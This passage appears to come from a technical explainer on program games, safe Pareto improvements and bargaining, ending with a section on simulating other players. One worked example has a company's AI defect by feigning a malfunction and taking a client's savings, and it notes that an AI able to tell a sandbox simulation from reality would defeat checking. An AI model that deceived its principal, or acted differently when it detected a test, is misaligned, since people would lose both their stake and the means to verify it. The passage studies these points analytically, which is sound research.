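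### Choosing the improvement is also a bargaining problem

The players still have to choose the same improvement. In the Scheduling Game, player 1 wants to turn a mismatch into a meeting at slot 1, and player 2 wants slot 2. If each writes a renegotiation function for their preferred slot, the functions specify different slots and both players get 0. Similarly, the stronger side in the territorial dispute may want a lottery that reflects its chance of winning the war, while the weaker side insists on a fair coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem for safe Pareto improvements.

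DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce the problem by letting each player name a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one. The programs find the outcomes in both sets and choose one that is efficient among them. If the sets don't overlap, the programs use their defaults.

With shared randomness, the programs can also mix slots, so the possible payoffs in the Scheduling Game form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3). Suppose the players' defaults pick different slots, and player 1 accepts any outcome that gives player 2 at most 1, including player 1's favourite, (3, 1). Player 2 likewise accepts any outcome that gives player 1 at most 1. The best outcome that both accept is (1, 1), so they meet at slot 3. If player 2 had also accepted (3, 1), they would have met at slot 1. Player 1 can thus accept a poor compromise without giving up the chance of a better result.

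When the overlap contains several efficient outcomes, the programs need a common rule, called a selection function, for choosing among them. If the rule favours player 1, player 2 can name a smaller set that leaves out the outcomes the rule would choose to player 1's advantage. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore conclude that players have no reason to prefer one rule to another, though they must still agree on one, just as they must agree on a programming language.

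### Making the offer depend on the other program

Naming a fixed set is not always safe. Suppose player 1 would accept only (1.5, 0.5), which the programs can reach by meeting at slot 1 half the time and choosing different slots the other half. Should player 1 also accept (1, 1)?

Whether player 1 wants to accept (1, 1) depends on which outcomes player 2 accepts. If player 2 accepts only (1, 1), player 1 raises its payoff from 0 to 1 by also accepting it. If player 2 accepts both outcomes, also accepting (1, 1) may lower player 1's payoff from 1.5 to 1, because neither outcome is better for both players and the selection function might choose (1, 1).

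In conditional set-valued renegotiation, a player's set of acceptable improvements can therefore depend on the other program. Each program contains a rule that computes this set from the other program's rule and the default outcome. The rest of the procedure is unchanged. Since the rules take each other as inputs, they form a small program game of their own, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that they always return a set.

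DiGiovanni and colleagues' main result concerns a particular way of enlarging the sets. The floor, which they call the Pareto meet minimum, is the pair of payoffs made up of each player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and the mixtures of the two. Each player's lowest payoff among these is 1, so the floor is (1, 1).

Now take the outcome that two programs would reach without any enlargement. Player 1 adds every outcome that

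- raises player 2's payoff to the floor if it was below, and otherwise leaves it unchanged, and
- gives player 1 at least the floor and at least as much as before.

Player 2 does the same with the roles swapped. If the programs would have failed to agree, player 1 adds every outcome on the line from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and player 2 adds every outcome on the line from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two lines cross at (1, 1). If the programs would have reached (1.5, 0.5), player 1 adds the line from (1.5, 1) to (3, 1), and player 2 adds the line from (1.5, 1) to (1.5, 2.5). These lines cross at (1.5, 1), so player 2 gains 0.5 and player 1 still gets 1.5.

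Player 1 can add these outcomes without risk if player 2 doesn't respond by becoming less generous. If player 2 accepts none of them, nothing changes. If player 2 accepts some, the new outcome is at least as good for both players as the old one. This last guarantee requires a selection function that never makes anyone worse off when the players add only outcomes that both like at least as much as the old one.

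By the theorem, if each player believes the other won't punish such additions, each expects to do at least as well by making them. When both make them, each is guaranteed at least the floor, even if their beliefs about each other's demands are wrong.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) explains the idea with two nations that can divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each of them 50. Each nation's worst efficient outcome is for the other to get the whole territory, so each has a floor of 0. If both agree to replace war with an outcome that gives each of them 0, and don't change how they bargain, they are both better off whenever they would have gone to war, and no worse off otherwise. Similarly, two nuclear powers that would each rather accept any demand than be annihilated can avoid annihilation.

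### How much the floor is worth

The floor varies widely between games. The table compares it with each game's lowest payoff and its minimax payoff. The figures are the same for both players.

| | Lowest payoff in the game | Minimax payoff | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Chicken** | −9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Scheduling Game** | 0 | 3/7 | 1 |

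In the Stag Hunt, hunting the stag together is the only efficient outcome, so the floor is the best payoff in the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one efficient outcome is for player 1 to cooperate while player 2 defects, which gives player 1 −1, the worst payoff in the game. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful there, since players can already secure 0 by defecting. Renegotiation helps most in games like Chicken and the Scheduling Game, where even giving way completely is better than a clash.

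In Chicken, a player's worst efficient outcome is to swerve while the other dares, so the floor is 1 each instead of −9. No single cell of the payoff matrix gives both players 1, but programs with shared randomness can average 1 each by crashing with probability 1/6 and both swerving otherwise. Yudkowsky's rule produces this result when each player claims the full 5. Macé and colleagues note that his procedure guarantees the floor when everyone uses it, but that he doesn't prove each player would choose to use it.

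Two programs can have a reason to agree on a lottery that includes a crash, even though they could agree to swerve and get 3 each. Suppose player 1's program demands 5 and offers (3, 3) if player 2 refuses. Player 2 would get 1 by giving way and 3 by refusing, so it would refuse. If player 1's program offers only (1, 1) after a refusal, player 2 gains nothing by refusing.

Renegotiation therefore avoids the weakness of a program that simply lowers its demands after a clash. If Bob's program falls back only to the floor, Alice gets no more by provoking a clash than by giving way.

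### How the floor changes the players' demands

A player who gains nothing by refusing also loses nothing. This changes which default programs are worth choosing. If both players' programs turn a crash into the lottery worth 1 each, their defaults are in effect playing this game:

| | Player 2's default swerves | Player 2's default dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's default swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
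| **Player 1's default dares** | 5, 1 | 1, 1 |

Daring is now at least as good as swerving whatever the other player does. If the players choose only between DareBot and SwerveBot as defaults, and each thinks there is any chance that the other will swerve, both choose DareBot and get 1. In the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, they would average about 2.67. The same happens in the Scheduling Game. Without renegotiation, "always slot 1" is worth submitting only if player 1 thinks the probability q that player 2 will give way is above 1/3. With slot 3 as the fallback, it earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q on average, which is more than 1 for any positive q.

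This is consistent with the definition of a safe Pareto improvement, which compares the outcomes of the same default programs with and without renegotiation. But players may choose more aggressive defaults because they know a clash will do less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

The floor also reduces the loss from resisting demands. In ordinary Chicken, FairBot's player loses 10 by daring against DareBot. With the floor, the player gets 1 whether it dares or swerves. If the other player's default is DareBot with probability q and FairBot otherwise, FairBot and SwerveBot both earn 3 − 2q. DareBot still gets only 1 against FairBot, so a player who expects to meet FairBot does better to submit FairBot too and get 3. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, punishment doesn't lower the punisher's payoff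 here, and players have no incentive to commit to daring against anyone who punishes it.

Which effect matters more depends on the defaults that players choose. Two players who want equal treatment can get 3 each, and a mistake would hurt them less. Two players who each hope the other will give way end up with 1 each. If one player submits a DareBot that doesn't renegotiate, FairBot still crashes into it and gets −9.

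The Center on Long-Term Risk considers what a player should require before agreeing to a safe Pareto improvement. One condition is that the other agent demands the same as it would have if the player had refused to take part. Renegotiation programs meet this condition when players choose them independently, because each program's default acts as if the other program were only a default. A stricter condition is that the other agent demands no more than it would have if it had known in advance that the player would refuse. An agent meets the first condition but not the second if, for example, it demands 60% of a resource from everyone only because it expects most others to renegotiate, and would otherwise have demanded 50%. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary.

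### Why the guarantee stops at the floor

The theorem can't guarantee more than the floor without further assumptions about what players believe. Suppose player 1 in the Scheduling Game is nearly certain that player 2 will accept (2.9, 1.1). Player 1 then has no reason to accept anything that gives player 2 more than 1.1. If player 2 is equally optimistic, player 2 accepts nothing that gives player 1 more than 1.1. The best outcome acceptable to both is (1.1, 1.1), although they could have had 2 each.

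The outcome (1.1, 1.1) is still inefficient, and DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no fixed number of further renegotiation rounds is certain to close the gap, even if both players gain in every round. A player who expects the other to make a large concession in the last round will offer only a tiny one in each round before it. If both players expect this, their concessions add up to very little. For any margin above the floor, however small, some beliefs satisfy the theorem's assumptions and leave both players within that margin. The proof covers games with a continuous range of possible payoffs in which the players can't all get their highest payoff at once.

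### Doubts about the assumptions on beliefs

The theorem assumes that player 1 believes player 2 won't respond to the extra offers by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that player 2 has no reason to bargain harder, because none of the extra offers is both better for player 2 and worse for player 1 than the outcome the players would have reached anyway.

This argument has a gap. Suppose the defaults don't match, and player 1 accepts only (3, 1). Player 2 then does best to accept it too and get 1, because refusing would leave both with 0. Now suppose player 1 also accepts the outcomes down to (1, 1). Player 2 can refuse (3, 1), settle at (1, 1) and still get 1, so it loses nothing by refusing and may gain if player 1 turns out to be more generous than expected. If player 2's program refuses for this reason, player 1's payoff falls from 3 to 1 because it accepted additional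 outcomes, which was supposed to be harmless.

In a later *Update for readers* of the 2024 post, one of its authors credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that the argument is "pretty questionable" as it stands. The proposed fix is to make the extra offer only if the other program doesn't bargain harder because of it. Player 1's program can read player 2's rule and check how player 2 would respond without the offer. If player 2 would have accepted (3, 1) without the offer but refuses with it, player 1's program withdraws the offer. Player 2 then gets 0 by refusing, so it again does better by accepting. The author calls this fix promising but is not very confident it works, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists it as still needing a formal check.

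Even with the repair, a player may worry about opponents that don't renegotiate. Such an opponent has no fallback offer to lose. It might check only whether a program uses safe Pareto improvements, take this as softness, and demand more. The no-punishment assumption rules this out by requiring the opponent to respond only to the default program. That is reasonable if the opponent examines the whole program, but it may choose to rely on rough signs because it fears that a closer look would make it exploitable, as Bob did when he avoided looking at Alice's program.

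The results also assume that players choose their programs independently. If one player moves first instead, that player may influence what the other submits, so the commitment races described earlier could begin before anyone can renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work in which the main argument seems to hold without this assumption, but it has not yet checked the details.

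### What the programs have to recognise

A renegotiation program has to recognise when the other program is also a renegotiation program, separate that program's default from its rule for renegotiating, and run both. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can do this by checking the other program's text against a known template. This is less fragile than CliqueBot, because only the template has to match. The defaults can be written in any way and can aim at different outcomes, which is when the players need to renegotiate.

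But two programmers who invent different templates get no benefit. Each program treats the other as one that doesn't renegotiate, and their defaults clash as before. The same happens if one program can't confirm that the other follows the template. The players therefore need to agree on the same template, but this is easier than agreeing on how to divide the gains because the template doesn't favour either side.

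To decide whether an offer is safe, a program must know both what the other program will do and what it would have done if the offer had been different. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this requirement demanding and plans to study whether players can manage without it.

### Comparison with talking before the game

In *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, Rabin (1994) had found a similar floor for two players who can't read each other's code but can talk for a long time before choosing their actions. He assumes that their behaviour, including what they say, forms an equilibrium. Each player then gets at least what they would get in their worst efficient Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, the efficient equilibria without randomising give the players 5 and 1, so this floor is 1, as it is for renegotiation programs. It is also 1 in the Scheduling Game.

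Rabin's players can't bind themselves to what they say, so his floor counts only outcomes that are equilibria of the base game. Programs can carry out agreements that are not equilibria, and DiGiovanni and colleagues' floor counts every efficient outcome. This is why their floor is so low in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The two results also differ in what players must know. In Rabin's equilibrium, the players correctly anticipate each other's strategies, apart from any randomising. He also studied players who reason sensibly but may be wrong about each other, and DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that these players are not guaranteed the floor. Costa-Gomes's *A suggested interpretation of some experimental results on preplay communication* adapts this version of the model to analyse experiments on the Battle of the Sexes, which resembles the two firms' game.

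The players who submit renegotiation programs may also be wrong about each other's demands, but they still reach the floor if the theorem's assumptions hold. Talk alone can't guarantee this, because a player who offers a compromise can't make the offer depend on what the other player would have done without it. A program that can read the other's code can make a conditional offer like this, and its owner can't withdraw it once both programs have been submitted.

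## Agreements that replace the game with a safer one

Renegotiation programs make a crash less harmful without changing the other outcomes, which gives players more reason to dare. Another kind of safe Pareto improvement replaces the whole game with one that has the same strategic structure. The players' incentives stay the same, so they should play the same way and get better results.

### Delegates with new instructions

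*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* gives the example of two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission to choose its country's policy. Each commission can raise an army or send only the country's leader, and it can demand the desert or refrain.

| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | Leader, demand | Leader, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
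| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Leader, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Leader, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, so both commissions do it. This leaves the four cells at the top left, which resemble Chicken. If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war and each gets a payoff of −3.

The parliaments can't predict how their commissions will play, so they can't work out which compromise would be better for both. Instead, each parliament publicly tells its commission not to raise an army, and to treat a clash between the two leaders' demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions now face the same four pairs of payoffs as before, with leaders in place of armies. If they would have gone to war, they now both send their leaders to demand the desert. The commissions treat this as worth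 −3, but it is actually worth 1 to each parliament. The other three results are worth the same as before.

Each instruction takes effect only if the other parliament gives a matching one. Otherwise the commission raises an army and demands the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can carry out any improvement of this kind in a program equilibrium, as long as the delegates' usual play gives each player at least the minimax payoff.

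The new instructions are better than the usual ones, but a parliament that expects the other side to give way might prefer to order its commission to demand the desert with an army no matter what. Oesterheld raised this problem, and the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses it. The Center suggests looking for improvements that work whatever programs the players would otherwise have chosen, as renegotiation is meant to do.

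### How plausible are the assumptions?

The argument assumes that delegates never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do, and that removing such actions doesn't change how the delegates play. The first assumption is standard in game theory, and no Nash equilibrium includes a strictly dominated action. But it fails when delegates can make binding commitments of their own. For example, cooperation is strictly dominated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet two FairBots cooperate. The assumption therefore suits delegates who can't read each other's code, even if the players can read each other's instructions.

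The same-structure assumption is that delegates play two games in the same way if the games have the same structure and no dominated actions. Two games have the same structure if their actions can be paired up so that each player's payoff v in one game becomes mv + b in the other. The numbers m and b can differ between players but not between outcomes, and m must be positive. Rescaling payoffs this way, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, never changes which of two gambles a player prefers.

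But people respond to things other than payoffs. Two people choosing a meeting time may both pick the first slot on a list, and reordering the list would change their choice without changing the game's structure. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context should be part of the game's description, but then the assumption no longer covers games that differ in context. They also point out that drivers in Chicken may win admiration for risking their lives, a reward they would lose in a safer copy of the game.

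The two assumptions are at least consistent with each other. For example, each delegate could have a book that lists one game of every structure, with a recommended move for each. A delegate who removes dominated actions, looks up the game with the same structure and follows the recommendation satisfies both assumptions, even if the recommendations in the two delegates' books are incompatible.

The assumptions are useful because they don't require predicting how a particular game will end. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers a friend who decides whether Alice and Bob will play Chicken or simply receive $5 each. The friend has to guess how they would play Chicken. The friend doesn't have to guess if the choice is instead between two versions of Chicken with the same structure, one of which gives both players more in every corresponding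 outcome.

### Token games

Players can also replace the game with a safer one without using delegates. In a token game, they choose symbolic moves that mean nothing by themselves, having agreed beforehand which real actions each pair of moves requires. For example, each player might write down a word, and both then reveal their words at the same time. The agreement can also call for a public coin toss to choose among several pairs of actions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies token games in which the players keep their own preferences, so nobody has to act as if a harmless result were a very bad one.

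*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), by the same researchers, works through a version of Chicken in which player 2 has an extra action, conceding, that gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

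Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so by the dominance assumption the players would ordinarily play as if conceding were impossible. But conceding produces a total of 8, while the other outcomes produce at most 6. If the players can make binding payments to each other, they can share this larger total through a token game:

| | Player 2 writes "dare" | Player 2 writes "swerve" |
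|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff v from ordinary Chicken becomes 0.5v + 2.5, halfway between v and 5. Unless both players write "dare", player 2 actually concedes and player 1 pays player 2 enough to produce the payoffs in the table. For example, if only player 1 writes "dare", player 1 receives 8 and pays 3. If both write "dare", a public random draw makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, so each averages −9 × 5/12 + 3 × 7/12 = −2.

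The incentives are the same as in Chicken. If the other player writes "dare" with probability q, writing "swerve" earns 4 − q on average and writing "dare" earns 5 − 7q. These are equal at q = 1/6, as before. In the mixed equilibrium, each player averages 3.83 instead of 2.67. Unlike renegotiation, the token game doesn't encourage daring, because it keeps some real crashes.

A player who is sure of winning gets 5 with or without the token game, so they lose nothing by agreeing to it, but they would refuse to settle for 4 each. The token game doesn't remove the incentive to commit first, because a player who is visibly bound to write "dare" gets 5 if the other gives way.

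### Why ordinary Chicken has no such improvement

Without the option to concede, the outcomes (5, 1) and (1, 5) are both efficient, so a safe Pareto improvement must leave both unchanged.

For player 1, the payoffs 5 and 1 must then become 5 and 1 again. If each payoff v becomes mv + b, this means

5m + b = 5 and m + b = 1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 4m = 4, so m = 1 and b = 0. Player 1's other payoffs, including the −9 from a crash, can't change either, and the same holds for player 2. The players can't improve only the crash payoffs, because the new game would no longer have the same structure.

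The same reasoning applies to any two-player token game in which two different pairs of payoffs are efficient. Payments between the players don't help in ordinary Chicken, because the three outcomes without a crash already have the highest possible total.

Players can avoid this obstacle by giving their delegates invented preferences. They could tell the delegates to value a clash of token moves at −9, but arrange for both players to swerve when a clash occurs. The delegates would face the same game as before, but the players would get 3 each instead of crashing.

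### Burning, transfers and outside contracts

A token game without payments can work if the dominated actions offer better outcomes that the players would otherwise miss. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, two countries dispute a sea route and normally claim only the part that neither yet owns. Claiming the whole route leaves a country worse off if it is the only one to do so, but if both claim it, the one that sends its navy gains more than it could from the disputed part. A token game can use these larger claims to turn each payoff v into 0.6v + 2. A war over the disputed part then gives each country a payoff of −4 instead of −10.

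Suppose the players can also burn utility, meaning they can commit to destroying some of their own payoff. This can keep a game's structure intact. In the version of Chicken with conceding, (1, 5) is the only efficient outcome the players would ordinarily reach. Player 2's payoff of 5 must stay fixed, and so must all of player 1's payoffs, because player 1 can get both more and less than 1. Player 2's other payoffs could rise, but player 1 would still have to get −9 after a clash, and without burning, only a certain crash would do this. With burning, the players can crash with probability 2/3 and swerve otherwise, which gives each −5. Player 1 then burns 4 to end at −9, so player 2 has gained 4 and player 1 is no worse off than before.

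A two-player game allows an improvement of this kind in exactly two cases, according to Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorem on burning. In the first, none of the outcomes left after removing dominated actions is efficient. In the second, the remaining outcomes include exactly one efficient pair of payoffs, this pair gives some player the highest of that player's remaining payoffs, and that player has at least one other possible payoff. If a token game without burning can't help, burning can help only one of the players.

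Transfers are more powerful because they make the total payoff the only limit. They always allow an improvement if none of the remaining outcomes has the highest total in the original game, as in the version of Chicken with conceding. If some do, an improvement requires that at least one player gets the same payoff in all of them, that this is the player's highest or lowest remaining payoff, and that the player also has another possible payoff. For example, suppose player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for daring alone in ordinary Chicken. Only that outcome has the highest total, 7. A token game with transfers can keep player 2's payoffs unchanged and turn each of player 1's payoffs v into 0.8v + 1.2, so that player 1 loses only 6 in a clash.

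Ordinary Chicken still requires outside money. The players agree to swerve whatever they write, then make payments that give each the payoff their written moves would have earned. If both wrote "dare", each earns 3 from swerving but must end up with −9, so together they owe an outsider 24. Before the game, they sell the outsider the right to this payment and split the price equally.

If the buyer expects the mixed equilibrium, in which both players dare once in 36 games, the right to collect 24 when both dare is worth 24/36 = 2/3. Each player receives 1/3 in advance. This raises every payoff by the same amount, so the game's structure stays the same. The players' average total rises from 5⅓ to 6, the most that Chicken allows. The contract works like insurance in reverse, since the players receive money first and pay later if both dare.

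Contracts with outsiders work in nearly every game, provided the buyer thinks each remaining outcome has some chance of happening and will pay for a right that might prove valuable. They fail only if all the remaining outcomes have the same total payoff and no dominated action could lead to a higher one. But the buyer must not influence play, and the players must make no other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by committing to strategies that make a clash more likely. The players also must not learn anything about each other from the price, so an escrow service may need to hide it until they have played.

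These results assume that players can transfer any amount of utility without loss. In the Chicken contract, each player has to pay 12 after a clash. This is hard to arrange if the players have little money or stand to lose their lives.

### How often the schemes work

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested every scheme except contracts with outsiders on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The table shows how often each scheme allowed an improvement and how much it raised the players' total payoff, averaged over all games. To calculate the gains, the researchers treated all outcomes left after removing dominated actions as equally likely.

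| Scheme | Games with an improvement | Average gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **One agreed result** | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| **One agreed result, with transfers** | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| **Delegates with new preferences** | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| **Delegates with new preferences and transfers** | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| **Token game** | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| **Token game with burning** | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| **Token game with transfers** | 46.3% | 0.151 |

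In the first two rows, the players agree on one result that is at least as good for both as any they might otherwise have reached. Token games without transfers do only slightly better. Adding transfers makes a large difference, but most of the extra improvements benefit only one player. Only one player could gain in 33% of all games, while both could gain in about 13%.

Random games probably make transfers look more useful than they are in bargaining. Two outcomes of a random game with independent payoffs almost never have exactly the same total, whereas all agreements to divide a fixed amount do. Transfers then fail for the same reason as in ordinary Chicken.

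Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the version of Chicken with conceding, they could add 1 to every payoff instead of moving each payoff halfway to 5. A player who expects to win would prefer adding 1, because the winner then gets 6 instead of 5. A player who fears a clash would prefer the halfway move, because a clash then gives −2 instead of −8. In about 63% of the random games where both players could gain from a token game with transfers, they preferred different improvements. For delegates with new preferences but no transfers, the figure was about 3%.

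Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever improvement the other proposes, as long as it can't be safely improved further. The player gives up some of the possible gain but avoids a new dispute, unless each player waits for the other to propose.

### Which schemes need readable code

Token games need only an enforceable contract. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* focuses on commitments that others can verify afterwards from the players' actions. A court can compare those actions with the words on the players' papers and the result of the public coin toss, without knowing how anyone chose their words. Players who aren't in the same room can use cryptography to seal their words until both have chosen. Burning, transfers and contracts with outsiders require enforceable payments, but not readable code.

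Sometimes a promise by one player is enough. In another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, Alice is a lawyer negotiating a contract with Bob. Whatever Bob does, Alice does better by hiding loopholes in the text, so he insists on a simple contract that leaves less room for them but gives both of them less flexibility. If Alice publicly promises not to use loopholes and would lose her reputation by breaking her word, Bob no longer needs the simple contract. They still have to bargain over the terms, but each player's payoff is now exactly 1 higher for every combination of demands.

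Delegates with new preferences are harder to verify. Each parliament must be confident that the other's commission treats a harmless clash as a disaster. A parliament might pay its commission accordingly under a public contract, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld think others would still need to see how the delegate makes its decisions. This may be possible if the delegate is software whose code they can read, but it is much harder if the delegates are people.

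DiGiovanni and colleagues' form of renegotiation works even in ordinary Chicken, but a contract can't enforce it unless the players can prove what they would have done without renegotiation. Without that proof, a player who would have swerved could claim that they would have dared. A player might be able to prove this without readable code, for example by announcing in advance that they will copy a public figure's strategy.

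## Trust games and one-sided code reading

Most of the games so far put both players in the same position, but in many dealings only one side takes a risk. An investor, for example, hands over money before knowing what the manager will do with it, and would gain by reading the manager's plans. The manager has nothing to fear from the investor, so the manager has little reason to read the investor's plans.

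### Paying to see what an AI will do

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn the other's action in advance. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting an AI from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, it pretends to malfunction and Bobble takes all $150,000.

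| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the AI defects with probability d, Alice's expected payoff from trusting it is 25 − 125d, so she trusts it only if d is at most 1/5. But if there is any chance that she trusts it, Bobble does best by making it defect. So in every Nash equilibrium, Alice walks out and both get 0.

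Now suppose Bobble shares some of the AI's source code. For a fee of 7, Alice can have a programmer run the AI in a sandbox and tell her exactly what it will do. She then trusts the AI if it will cooperate and walks out if it won't. This gives her a third option:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If the AI always cooperated, Alice would save the fee and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then gain by making it defect. An equilibrium with cooperation therefore requires both sides to randomise. Alice is willing to do so only if trusting blindly and simulating earn her the same:

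25 − 125d = 18 − 25d, so d = 7/100.

Let s be the probability that Alice simulates. Bobble gets 25 if the AI cooperates. If it defects, Bobble gets 150 when Alice trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates, for an average of 150(1 − s). The two payoffs are equal at s = 5/6.

In this equilibrium, Alice averages 16.25 and Bobble 25, compared with 0 each before. Alice loses her savings only when the AI defects and she hasn't checked, which happens about 1.2% of the time.

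Simulation makes cooperation possible, but the players can still end up at the old outcome, where Alice walks out. If the AI defects at least 72% of the time, a simulation isn't worth 7 to Alice, so she leaves. Bobble then gets 0 whatever its AI would have done, so it has no reason to change the AI.

The result also depends on the simulation being accurate. Bobble could show Alice fake code or change the AI afterwards, and it may not want to reveal trade secrets. The AI must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real thing. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable.

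### Why Alice doesn't check more when checking is cheaper

If the simulation fee is c instead of 7, Bobble, the AI, defects with probability c/100, but Alice still simulates it five times out of six. She has to simulate at the rate that leaves Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on her fee.

A lower fee instead changes how often the AI defects. Compared with trusting blindly, simulating saves Alice 100 each time the AI defects, so if the AI defects with probability d, simulating is worth 100d to her on average. She is willing to randomise between the two only if this equals the fee. When the fee falls from 7 to 1, the AI's rate of defection falls from 7% to 1%, and Alice's average payoff rises from 16.25 to 23.75. Bobble's stays at 25. If the fee is above 20, Alice would rather walk out, and this equilibrium disappears.

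Kovařík and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in every finite two-player game. As the simulation cost changes, the simulating player's strategy stays the same and the other player's strategy changes linearly, except at a finite number of threshold costs where the equilibria can jump.

### When simulation helps both players

Bobble can't make a believable promise. If it could openly commit its AI to one action before Alice chose, it would commit to cooperating, Alice would trust it, and both would get 25. A generalised trust game is any game in which both players do strictly better than in any Nash equilibrium of the base game whenever player 2 commits to its best single action and player 1 gives a best response.

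According to the theorem, if player 1 can simulate player 2 in a generalised trust game at a low enough cost, some equilibrium with simulation is strictly better for both players than every Nash equilibrium of the base game. The one technical condition is that if player 1 has several best responses to an action by player 2, they must all give player 2 the same payoff.

The proof builds an equilibrium like Alice and Bobble's. Player 2 usually takes the action it would have committed to but occasionally takes a tempting alternative, while player 1 sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts. As the cost of simulation approaches zero, so does the probability of the tempting alternative, and the players get almost what they would have got if player 2 had committed.

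### When simulation does harm

In other games, simulation can hurt either player or both. In each example below, player 1 is the one who can simulate. The first is the Commitment Game:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does, so player 1 plays down. Player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If player 2 knows that player 1 will simulate player 2 and choose the best response, player 2 still gets 1 by playing left, but gets 2 by playing right, because player 1 then plays up. Player 2 therefore plays right, and player 1's payoff falls from 2 to 1.

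If simulation costs 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 simulates half the time and otherwise plays up, while player 2 plays right 95% of the time. On average, player 1 gets 0.95 and player 2 gets 2. The original equilibrium remains, but it disappears if someone pays player 1 to simulate. Player 1 would rather be unable to read player 2's plans, even if reading them were free, because player 1's ability to read them lets player 2 act as if it had committed first.

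Similarly, in Chicken, if someone pays player 1 to simulate player 2, the only remaining equilibrium is the one where player 2 dares and player 1 swerves. In the Stag Hunt, the same payment benefits both players because it removes the equilibrium in which both hunt hare.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. For example, player 2 picks a number from 1 to 3 and player 1 tries to guess it. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the guess is right and loses 1 to player 2 if it is wrong.

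| | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 picks 2 | Player 2 picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 guesses 1** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 guesses 2** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 guesses 3** | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Without simulation, both players choose at random, and player 1 loses 1/3 on average. If the fee for simulating is less than 4/3, player 1 always simulates and wins. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every zero-sum game, the ability to simulate never hurts player 1 and never helps player 2. Since the players have no joint gain available in these games, any fee player 1 pays reduces their combined payoff.

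Simulation can also destroy cooperation that relies on privacy. In one game, player 1 invites player 2 to found a company. If player 2 joins, the company succeeds, and player 2 protects its share of the profits with a four-letter password. Player 1 can then leave the money alone or try to steal it by entering a password. If the guess is wrong, player 1 goes to jail.

| | Player 2 declines | Player 2 joins |
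|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 leaves the money alone** | 0, 0 | 100, 100 |
| **Player 1 enters a wrong password** | 0, 0 | −999, 123 |
| **Player 1 enters the right password** | 0, 0 | 200, −10 |

There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a guess will almost certainly fail, and without simulation both players get 100. But once player 2 has joined, player 1 would pay anything up to 100 for a simulation that reveals the password. Player 2 expects this and declines to join, so both get 0.

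A moderate simulation cost is sometimes best for both players. Suppose player 2 can offer either this joint project or a guessing game with a stake of 150 and so many numbers that a blind guess almost never succeeds. Either player can walk out. Simulation costs c and reveals both the number and the password.

| | Player 2 walks out | Player 2 offers the guessing game | Player 2 offers the joint project |
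|---|---|---|---|
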